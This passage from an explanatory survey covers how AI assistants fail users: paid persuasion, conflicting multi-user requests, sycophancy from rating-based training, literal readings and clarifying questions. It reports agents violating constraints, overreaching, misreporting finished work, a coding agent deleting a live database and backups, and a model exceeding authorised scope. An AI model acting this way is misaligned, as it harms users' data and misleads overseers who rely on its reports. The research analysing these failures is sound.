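It is less clear that participants lost anything. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse than the others on average. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. Some people evidently objected to the steering, but most of those who had kept their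 book still wanted it.

Wu and colleagues show that models will recommend a flight at twice the price, and Salvi and colleagues show that people often follow a persuasive assistant. Neither shows that real travellers would pay the extra $800, and people may well be more careful with an expensive flight than with a free book.

### The case for advertising

According to Maier, Sopa and colleagues, Google brought adverts to AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. When OpenAI announced its test, it promised to label the adverts, show them separately from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers.

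Supporters of advertising can reasonably argue that models are expensive to run and that adverts can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. Adverts have paid for search engines for decades. A sponsored product may be what the user needs, and a clear label lets people judge the recommendation for themselves.

The book experiments support part of this case. When the assistant only placed sponsored books first, people chose them about as often as they did on the search page. An advert that is separate from the answer may therefore do little to distort a user's choice, at least if the model is not told to promote it.

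The results give much less support to the idea that a label makes persuasion harmless. In the group where 55.5% chose a sponsored book, detection accuracy was only 35.1%, even though everyone had received a warning and could see the labels. Such low accuracy counts against the explanation that people knowingly chose a sponsored book because it appealed to them, which a label isn't supposed to prevent. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't connect a "Sponsored" label with the possibility that the assistant's advice was biased.

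Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. If people can see a label and still not understand what it implies, the second option requires more than labeling. A rule that kept paid promotion out of the assistant's own advice would be simpler for users, but it would also ban the form of advertising that sells best.

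### Several users with incompatible requests

Users of a shared assistant can also have conflicting goals. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine a chief executive who tells a company's assistant to halt development of a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates on a personal blog.

Chat software is awkward to use when a system serves several people at once. The interfaces that researchers tested had only one user role, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests in the same message, each labeled with a name. Training also usually rewards a model for satisfying one person at a time.

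Yang and colleagues treat the assistant's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted total:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U measures how well the action serves one user, and the corresponding w is that user's priority. Some actions are off limits however high their total. For example, the assistant may not satisfy a junior employee's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, or reveal private information to someone who has no right to see it.

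The formula does not specify who sets the weights. The researchers fixed them in advance, so their tests show whether a model can apply a stated order of priority, not whether that order is fair. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities at work, and recommend letting users contest the assistant's decisions.

The study covered 26 models. One test measured how accurately a model carried out the requests it should have accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%.

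In another test, the assistant guarded confidential records, such as a salary database. GPT-5.6 Sol protected the information almost perfectly, with a privacy score of 99.9, but scored only 60.4 for helping people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both measures, which shows that a model can protect confidential information and still be helpful.

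Arranging a meeting was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3, the best model at this task, found a time that suited everyone in only 80.1% of cases. Llama-3-70B sometimes announced that everyone had agreed after one participant had said the time didn't work. The participants were simulated, and real colleagues might behave differently, but people who receive a false announcement like this have no obvious reason to check it with each other.

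Privacy also limits how much an assistant can explain. In the conflicts between agents covered in the previous section, it was often best to describe the problem and let the user decide. But if an assistant turns down an engineer's request because of a confidential instruction from the chief executive, a full explanation would reveal the instruction. The assistant can still say that it has a conflicting instruction it can't discuss, so the engineer at least knows to ask someone.

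### How training on ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, can develop even when the system serves no sponsor or second user. Training itself can produce it, because the reward model learns only which responses people prefer.

Suppose someone asks for feedback on a weak business plan. One response praises the plan, and the other points out that its costs exceed its likely income. Raters choose between them without ever finding out whether the business failed. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer the praise, a reward model trained on their choices will score praise slightly higher. An assistant trained to get the highest possible score will then praise such plans nearly always, rather than 55% of the time, because praise scores higher each time. Developers restrain this tendency by limiting how far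 training can change the model and by rewarding accuracy separately, but these measures don't eliminate it.

This is a goal conflict because the assistant is pursuing the user's approval rather than what the user needs. The flattery conflicts with the user's intention if they wanted an honest opinion. Even if they were hoping for praise, it may conflict with their interest. This second case is particularly hard to detect because the user got what they wanted and will probably rate the reply highly.

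In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably sycophantic. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of what went wrong. Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI also changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. A hidden system prompt can therefore make an assistant more honest, even though it can also make one favour a sponsor.

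### What sycophantic advice does to people

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people's judgement of their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to AI advice about conflicts with others. In one analysis, participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.1 points higher on being in the right and 1.4 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again, although the effects on moral trust and willingness to use it again mostly disappeared when the AI had a more human-like style.

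If people prefer an assistant that flatters them, companies have a commercial reason to provide one. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found little sign of such a preference among 1,500 participants, who made decisions in 30 settings drawn from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, though most of the experts surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy.

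The difference may lie in what people were asking about. Someone deciding how to invest has reason to want correct information, whereas someone who has quarrelled with a friend may mainly want reassurance. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's stated intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices.

A study of donations found even less effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The prize was real, and the researchers promised to divide it as the winner had chosen. Some participants first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest did not discuss it.

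The AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants could tell that it was more sycophantic, yet they considered it more rational, trustworthy and convincing. They also saw both human and AI advisers as less manipulative when the advisers seemed more sycophantic.

None of this led to a significant difference in donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction in giving from AI advice.

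The AI's own answers changed far more than the participants' did. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, within a pound of what human advisers suggested. Maier, Wong and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the user's point of view. One could call that sycophancy, though few people would want an adviser who told everyone to donate the entire prize.

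## Literal readings, wrong guesses and ignored instructions

An assistant can also fail a user without having a conflicting goal. It may guess wrong about what a request leaves out, or do something the user plainly told it not to do.

### What a request leaves unsaid

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described how people understand each other despite leaving much unsaid. According to his cooperative principle, people normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, and they assume that others do the same. If a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is open, because mentioning it would otherwise be pointless. Grice called such an unstated suggestion an implicature.

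He divided the principle into four maxims, and an assistant can miss what a user implies under any of them:

- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. A user asks an assistant to delete some of the drafts in a folder. "Some" implies "not all", since a person who wanted them all gone would have said so. An assistant that deletes every draft has, strictly speaking, deleted some.
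- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. After an assistant loses a file, the user writes, "Perfect, just what I needed." This is so obviously untrue that a person would recognise a complaint, but an assistant might treat it as praise.
- Relation: be relevant. A user writes, "Find me a pharmacy. My train gets in at eleven tonight." The arrival time is relevant because the pharmacy has to be open then, and the nearest one may not be.
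- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Copy the photos to the laptop and wipe the memory card" implies an order. An assistant that runs both steps at once may destroy the photos.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "delete some of the drafts, in fact all of them". A listener's conclusion about what the speaker implied is therefore always a guess, though often a very safe one.

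Questions often cause misunderstandings, because people use them both to get information and to make requests. In one coding session that Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent sensibly treated this as a request to add pagination. In another, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent treated this as a complaint and changed the format. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape, so the change had to be reversed.

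### Three ways to get an instruction wrong

Suppose a user writes, "Cut this report to one page, and don't touch the charts."

An assistant asked to fit text on one page might shrink it until nobody can read it. This literal reading satisfies the words of the request but defeats their obvious purpose.

A wrong guess happens when a request leaves a choice open and the assistant picks an option the user didn't mean. For example, the assistant might remove the methods section and keep the background when the user wanted the opposite.

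Or it might delete a chart to make room. This is an ignored instruction, because the words were clear and the assistant didn't follow them.

These failures need different remedies. The assistant needs no more information to avoid the tiny print, since hardly anyone would want it. To choose between the methods and the background, it needs to ask the user or find a clue elsewhere. But the user has already said what to do about the charts, so a question or a clearer request would add little. (Whether an ignored instruction counts as an interpretation gap at all is a matter for a later section.)

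Overreach, doing more than the user asked or allowed, can accompany a wrong guess or an ignored instruction. If an assistant is asked to cut a report and also rewrites its conclusions, it may have misjudged what "cut" covers, or it may have ignored an instruction to leave the conclusions alone.

### Literal objectives before and after language models

The classic account of literal objectives with harmful side effects is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which deals mainly with systems that learn to maximise a numerical reward. In one example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward, so the robot may learn to knock the vase over whenever that is the quickest route. The designers could add a penalty for broken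 vases, but they can't list everything else in the room that a robot might damage.

The reward in the 2016 example contained no information about the vase. A present-day assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language usually has the relevant information, either from its training or in files it can open, but may not use it. A language model has learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken, so a person who asks it to move the box shouldn't have to mention the vase.

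Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that tries the payment again. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that does just what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The owner never said to charge each customer only once, but would obviously want that.

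The researchers built 64 programming and research tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The initial instruction covered at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. With complete instructions, the eight strongest models finished between 61% and 83% of the tasks. With partial instructions, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 64.1% to 10.9%, and the best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, finished only 28.1%.

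Liu and colleagues also compared two briefings, telling agents either to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing further, or to treat it as evidence of what the task required, inspect the project and ask when necessary. With the second briefing, all eight models met more of the requirements on their first attempt, by 16 to 34 percentage points. A deployer can therefore reduce literal reading just by changing the standing instructions, though the benefit varies by model. The second briefing closed more than half of the gap between literal and fully informed performance for Kimi K3, but less than a third for GPT-5.6 Sol.

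The agent often had the relevant information when it failed. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts across all twelve models they tested, including four weaker ones, and found that the agent mishandled evidence in 72. In 25 cases, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documentation with one of its own. In 21, a test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In 10, the agent acted on a mistaken belief of the user's that the project's records contradicted.

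These success rates come from tasks in which researchers deliberately withheld most of what mattered and a language model played the user. But in 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, 56% of the initial instructions also left out something that later proved necessary. Users added requirements later, and an agent could have inferred about half of the useful ones from the project itself. The rest had to come from the users, who may not have decided on them when they made the request.

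### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a developer asks for pagination, and the agent is 70% sure this means numbered pages. The alternative is infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. Building the wrong one wastes 20 minutes, while asking the developer takes 1 minute.

If the agent goes ahead with numbered pages, it loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. Asking loses only 1 minute, so it should ask. More generally, a question is worth asking when:

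chance of error × cost of error > cost of the question

With these costs, the threshold is 1/20, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

This assumes that the answer settles the matter. If the answer would only halve the chance of error, asking takes 1 minute, and an average of 3 more are lost to the remaining mistakes. The total of 4 minutes is still better than 6, but the threshold rises to 10%.

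In Tang and colleagues' pagination session, the agent built infinite scroll, and the developer had to ask how to reach the next page. The agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. It could probably have avoided the confusion by asking a short question before it started building.

The threshold for asking depends heavily on how much time a mistake would waste. A one-minute question about a button's colour is never worthwhile if the developer can fix a wrong choice in 30 seconds, even if the agent is certain to choose wrong. If a mistake would destroy 200 hours of work, the same question is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.008%. An agent should therefore almost always ask before doing something destructive that nobody requested.

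*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler version of this rule. Under its prompt, an agent rates its uncertainty about a request from 0 to 1 and must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice the request leaves open. But the scale doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be, so a threshold that suits button colours may be far too high for deletions.

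Small risks also add up. Suppose a task involves ten independent choices, each with a 3% chance of an error that would waste the same 20 minutes. No single choice justifies a separate question, but there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong, and the average loss is again 6 minutes. The agent could list all ten assumptions in one message, which is worth sending if the developer can check it in less than 6 minutes and would catch any errors.

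All of this depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. If it puts its chance of being right at 97% when it is really 70%, it won't ask, and it will lose 6 minutes on average rather than the 0.6 it expects.

### The cost of too many questions

An agent's question may take only a minute to answer, but it interrupts whatever the user is doing, and if the user has gone home, the agent may sit idle until morning. People who receive a stream of trivial questions may also start approving everything without reading it, and then the agent can't rely on their answers to learn what they want.

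Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use a score that penalises both too few questions and too many. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap in the request. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. The score combines them as follows:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its score is 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues point out that answering 50 questions would take longer than doing the work by hand.

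The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, which won't suit every task. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a medical database should probably tolerate many unnecessary questions to avoid one wrong guess.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each of 300 database and programming tasks. About 42% of the gaps were missing details, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous, and the rest were contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that named schools in southern California. Many gaps became apparent only after the AI agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions at any time.

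The table shows how often each model completed a task within three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
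| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex seldom asked questions and resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini resolved 59% of them, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude resolved 61%, but in 45% of the cases that the researchers classified as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

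The test is harsher than most real work. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could almost never get past without asking, and an agent failed if it left even one unresolved. The simulated colleague answered only questions that targeted a gap and called everything else an "irrelevant question", whereas a real colleague would often guess what the agent meant. The low completion rates therefore overstate how often agents fail in practice, but recall was still poor.

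These models are no longer the newest, but *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, found that the problem persisted in agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Customised instructions could help, though their effect depended on the agent program.

Coding agents seem to understand the purpose of a request better than the details needed to carry it out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary information Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode established before writing code. All three did best on the goal and scope of the request. Codex established only about 42% of what it needed to know about the structure of the code and the meaning of the data. Claude Code established 80% of what it needed to know about where to make a change, but only 42% about the constraints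 on the change and how to check it.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also gave it a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than which details are usually missing from database tasks.

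Agents need to learn when a question is necessary, not just to ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method whose agent asked about 85.6% of vague requests and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all requests, including clear ones. Other methods produced similar rates of asking but much worse judgement. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that first looks for a wide range of possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. Across four coding agents with the same five-question limit, this approach struck a better balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones than letting the model decide whether to ask.

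### What goes wrong in real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment in ordinary work, where nobody had deliberately created the gaps. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Most were chat histories that developers had published themselves, and the rest came from developers who had opted into public logging. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, while others ran one from the command line and tended to delegate broader tasks.

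The researchers used GPT-5.4 to read each session and extract episodes of misalignment, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model rejected episodes that the quotations didn't support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. It then labelled what went wrong in each episode, why, what the consequences were and whether anyone resolved the problem.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the model an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 72% of the time for causes and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts agreed with each other about causes only 65% of the time, so the figures for causes are rougher than the others.

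| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
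| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode could have several labels.

In the study, developers objected to ignored instructions more often than to misread ones. One agent expanded a small database change into a full migration, and others marked tasks as finished without the approval the developer had required. The study's categories don't separate literal readings from wrong guesses, so it gives no estimate of how common literal readings are.

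The researchers attributed 15.36% of episodes to an underspecified instruction and could not determine the cause of another 26.85%. Even if unclear requests caused all the undetermined cases, better wording would have prevented fewer than half of the episodes. Underspecified instructions accounted for 44.10% of the misread intentions.

The most common cause, at 36.49%, was "instruction-following failure". This label explains little, because the researchers used it when an agent didn't follow a clear instruction and they could find no more specific reason. Other causes included acting before checking the state of the project (11.11%), expanding the scope of a task (9.47%), losing track of earlier context (4.30%) and following default habits despite a stated preference (2.44%).

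Inaccurate reports make other failures harder to catch. When a colleague says a job is finished, people usually assume the colleague has grounds for saying so, as Grice's maxim of quality requires. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then ran into an error caused by a missing database column.

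In most episodes (90.50%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused system damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data. Agents working from the command line were more likely to affect things beyond the code, such as live websites.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. The 2.99% figure probably understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a mistake the agent fixed before anyone complained would normally not count as an episode.

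Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent relative to the number of messages developers sent. Constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases, while faulty code and misdiagnoses made up a shrinking share. The share of constraint violations grew both in editors and on the command line. For inaccurate reports, the trend wasn't statistically significant in either group alone, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions. Because misalignment declined overall, agents didn't necessarily violate constraints more often than before.

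Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours early adopters willing to publish their logs, and leaves out private projects and work inside companies. They also expect developers to complain about violated instructions more reliably than about small coding errors, which they may just fix themselves. This would inflate the share of constraint violations. The order of the categories therefore reflects what developers complained about in public logs, and could differ from the order of agents' actual errors.

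### A deleted database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, and also erased the backups. The press accounts all rely on PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

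The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. As Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test system. The volume held the live data and the backups. The newest usable backup was three months old, so the company had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

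Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes much of its reply. The agent cited a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git manages versions of code, so read literally, the rule doesn't cover a cloud provider's storage. But the rule's purpose is clear enough, and the agent wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than the examples in the rule. Crane said the rules the agent cited were consistent with both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules.

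The reports differ on whether the agent was acting on a command, which affects how to classify the case. Business Today says that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which would make the deletion a wrong guess about what the command covered. The other accounts describe the deletion as the agent's own idea, which would make it overreach. The agent's reply, as quoted by Business Today, supports the other accounts because it includes the words "you never asked me to delete anything". But the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

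Asking first would have been a small delay compared with losing three months of bookings. But the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system, and an agent may not ask if it is confident in a wrong assumption. Such mistakes are a further reason for the technical barriers that Xie and colleagues recommend. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that safety rules in prompts don't work as enforceable controls. Here, Railway's system required no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and the agent's access token allowed far more than its task needed. With a narrower token, the agent could have made the same mistake without reaching the live database.

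### Persistence and permission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Both problems closely match the two whose share grew in Tang and colleagues' sessions.

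According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking the user's permission, and did not always accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also used external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. A user who asks an agent to repair a website doesn't want it to give up at the first error message, but may not want it to get around the problem by using another account. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain considers it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

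## Requests made before users know what they want

When a developer asks for pagination and means numbered pages, there is a right answer, and a coding agent can weigh the interruption of asking against the harm of guessing wrong. Other users make a request before they have decided what they want. A person who asks for an essay about their grandmother may not have decided whether to write a portrait, a family history or a thank-you, and may find out only by writing some of it. An assistant can't infer this user's intentions on the most important points because the user hasn't formed them yet.

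### The Fantasia argument

*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) argues that alignment research has mostly overlooked requests that users make before they know what they want. The title refers to the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and falls asleep, and the broom keeps going until the room floods.

Jo and colleagues argue that people usually begin complex tasks with an abstract aim and make it concrete through sketches, partial attempts and changes of mind. People often ask for help before they have done this. Drawing on earlier studies, the researchers suggest several reasons: people prefer quick results to slow planning, they may assume that a fluent assistant can work out goals they haven't stated, and some of what they want is hard to put into words, even if they would recognise it when they saw it.

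Assistants tend to treat a prompt as a complete specification. Training rewards a model for answering each request, so it tends to produce a finished result whether or not the user is ready for one. The products encourage this too, since a single text box invites one-shot requests and a subscription makes each extra prompt feel free.

If both premises hold, the assistant has to fill the gaps with decisions the user hasn't yet made. Jo and colleagues conclude that developers should consider who does which part of the thinking, as well as what the user wants.

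That conclusion also depends on the value judgement that users are better off making these decisions themselves, which is plausible for a student's homework but much less so for a letter cancelling a gym membership. The film is an imperfect illustration because Mickey never wanted a flood. The broom is closer to the robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to.

### Three failures

Jo and colleagues describe three overlapping failures.

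Premature execution means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want. For example, a user asks for a draft essay, and the assistant chooses the structure, tone and content and returns a polished draft. If the user then realises that the essay should be about something else, most of the draft is useless.

Anchoring is the influence of early output on later thinking. A user revising an essay drafted by an AI system may keep the draft's opening and order of topics just because they are already on the page. The essay may improve with every revision and still not be the one the user would have chosen to write.

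False satisfaction occurs when an exchange feels successful at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals. For example, a student asks an assistant to solve a problem set, receives complete solutions with explanations, and still can't solve similar problems alone. False satisfaction doesn't always involve unformed intent. This student's intention may have been clear, and the assistant served it at the expense of the student's interest, as a sycophantic assistant does.

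The paper proposes a score for each failure. For premature execution, the score at each step of the conversation is:

commitment × (1 − clarity) × revision burden

Commitment is how firmly the assistant settles on one result, and clarity is how well the user knows what they want, both from 0 to 1. Revision burden is the later work that the step causes, measured here in minutes. Suppose a user with a clarity of 0.2 receives a full draft, with a commitment of 1, and spends 60 minutes reworking it. The score is 1 × (1 − 0.2) × 60 = 48. For the same user, an outline with a commitment of 0.3 that takes 10 minutes to rework scores 2.4.

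If a user accepts the draft unchanged, the revision burden score is zero, even if the assistant made every decision. The anchoring score would detect this because it measures how closely the final text resembles the assistant's suggestions, but it would also penalise a draft that the user kept because it was good.

### Matching help to the stage of work

Jo and colleagues want assistants to identify the type of task and its usual stages, estimate which stage the user has reached, and offer only help that suits that stage. If an essay has no main idea yet, the assistant might suggest angles or ask what the user most wants to say. Once the user has an outline, it could write a draft. The interface would show the assistant's estimate, so that the user could correct it or return to an earlier stage.

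The assistant can ask for more context when it is unsure of the stage, but this takes up the user's time. Jo and colleagues would have it minimise:

expected cost of an unsuitable response + λ × cost of gathering context

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the user's impatience counts. The calculation resembles the earlier one for when to ask a question, except that it also counts later harm from an unsuitable response, such as a student failing to learn. The researchers acknowledge that such harm is hard to measure.

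Their paper is a position paper, and its test of existing methods was qualitative. They wrote 11 requests about writing, personal advice, maths and coding, and gave them to CollabLLM and Star-Gate, two systems designed to work more collaboratively with users. They tried each request with and without background information about the user and judged the replies themselves. CollabLLM often gave a full answer too early. For example, it gave a complete worked solution to a maths student who didn't understand why a method worked. Star-Gate tended to ask irrelevant questions. When a writer wanted to improve a paragraph about a girl playing football, it asked about the writer's social life.

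These cases show that both failures can occur, but not how often, or whether users end up worse off. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, when a beginner's short program prints the wrong number, Jo and colleagues would have the assistant ask what the beginner expected rather than fix the bug. Many beginners would probably prefer a fix with an explanation, which is roughly what CollabLLM gave.

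### The case for just writing the draft

Some users want the assistant to decide. A person who needs a polite reply to an invitation rarely wants to explore its tone, and may have already decided to leave the wording to the assistant. Jo and colleagues accept that people tend to prefer quick, low-effort exchanges, and that deliberately slowing these down creates a tension between usability and paternalism.

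Long and Chilton point out that a draft can also help people discover what they want. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls tentative early answers a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful, since users usually expect a provisional reply rather than repeated questions. This is a strong argument against withholding drafts, but the risk of anchoring remains. Three short openings that take different approaches might help the essay writer at least as much as one polished draft, with less risk of settling their ideas too soon.

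The proposal is weakest where the assistant has to guess who is asking. Jo and colleagues note that the same maths problem could come from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who just needs the answer. An assistant that wrongly assumes the user is a student will teach the method to an engineer who doesn't need it. Letting users override the assistant solves the engineer's problem, but the student can also type "just give me the answer", and an assistant that always honours that request can't ensure that students work through the method.

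Waiting is easier to justify when an agent acts on the user's behalf, because the user can delete a premature draft but can't unsend an email the agent has sent to their landlord.

### Unformed, changed and contradictory intent

Unformed intent is easy to confuse with other reasons a user's requests change. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant for their sister's birthday.

| Situation | The user's intent | Useful response |
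|---|---|---|
| The user hasn't considered whether to have a party or a quiet meal | Unformed | Suggest a few different kinds of evening |
| The user asks for a table for eight, then two guests drop out | Changed | Use the new number and drop the old one |
| The user sets a limit of €30 a head, then asks for a €90 tasting menu | Contradictory | Point out the conflict and ask which matters more |
| The user knew from the start that their sister is vegetarian, but mentions it only in the third message | Fixed but revealed gradually | Add the requirement and reconsider earlier suggestions |

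The assistant sees only the messages, which may not reveal the user's situation. If a user requests a tasting menu that exceeds their stated budget, they may have overlooked the price or decided to spend more. Asking them usually settles this. Asking is less reliable when users don't yet know what they want, because a user asked to choose between a party and a quiet meal may give whichever answer comes to mind and regret it later.

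### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models have trouble even when the user's intent is fixed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. They split each instruction into pieces, one giving the general aim and each of the others adding a detail. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, models also received each instruction in a single message, either in its original wording or as a list of the pieces. The researchers ran each version ten times on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

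On average, models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction gradually, in pieces, than when they received it all at once. On database queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.3 to 43.8. Rewording the instruction explains little of the drop, since models given all the pieces at once in a list achieved 95.1% of their score with the original text.

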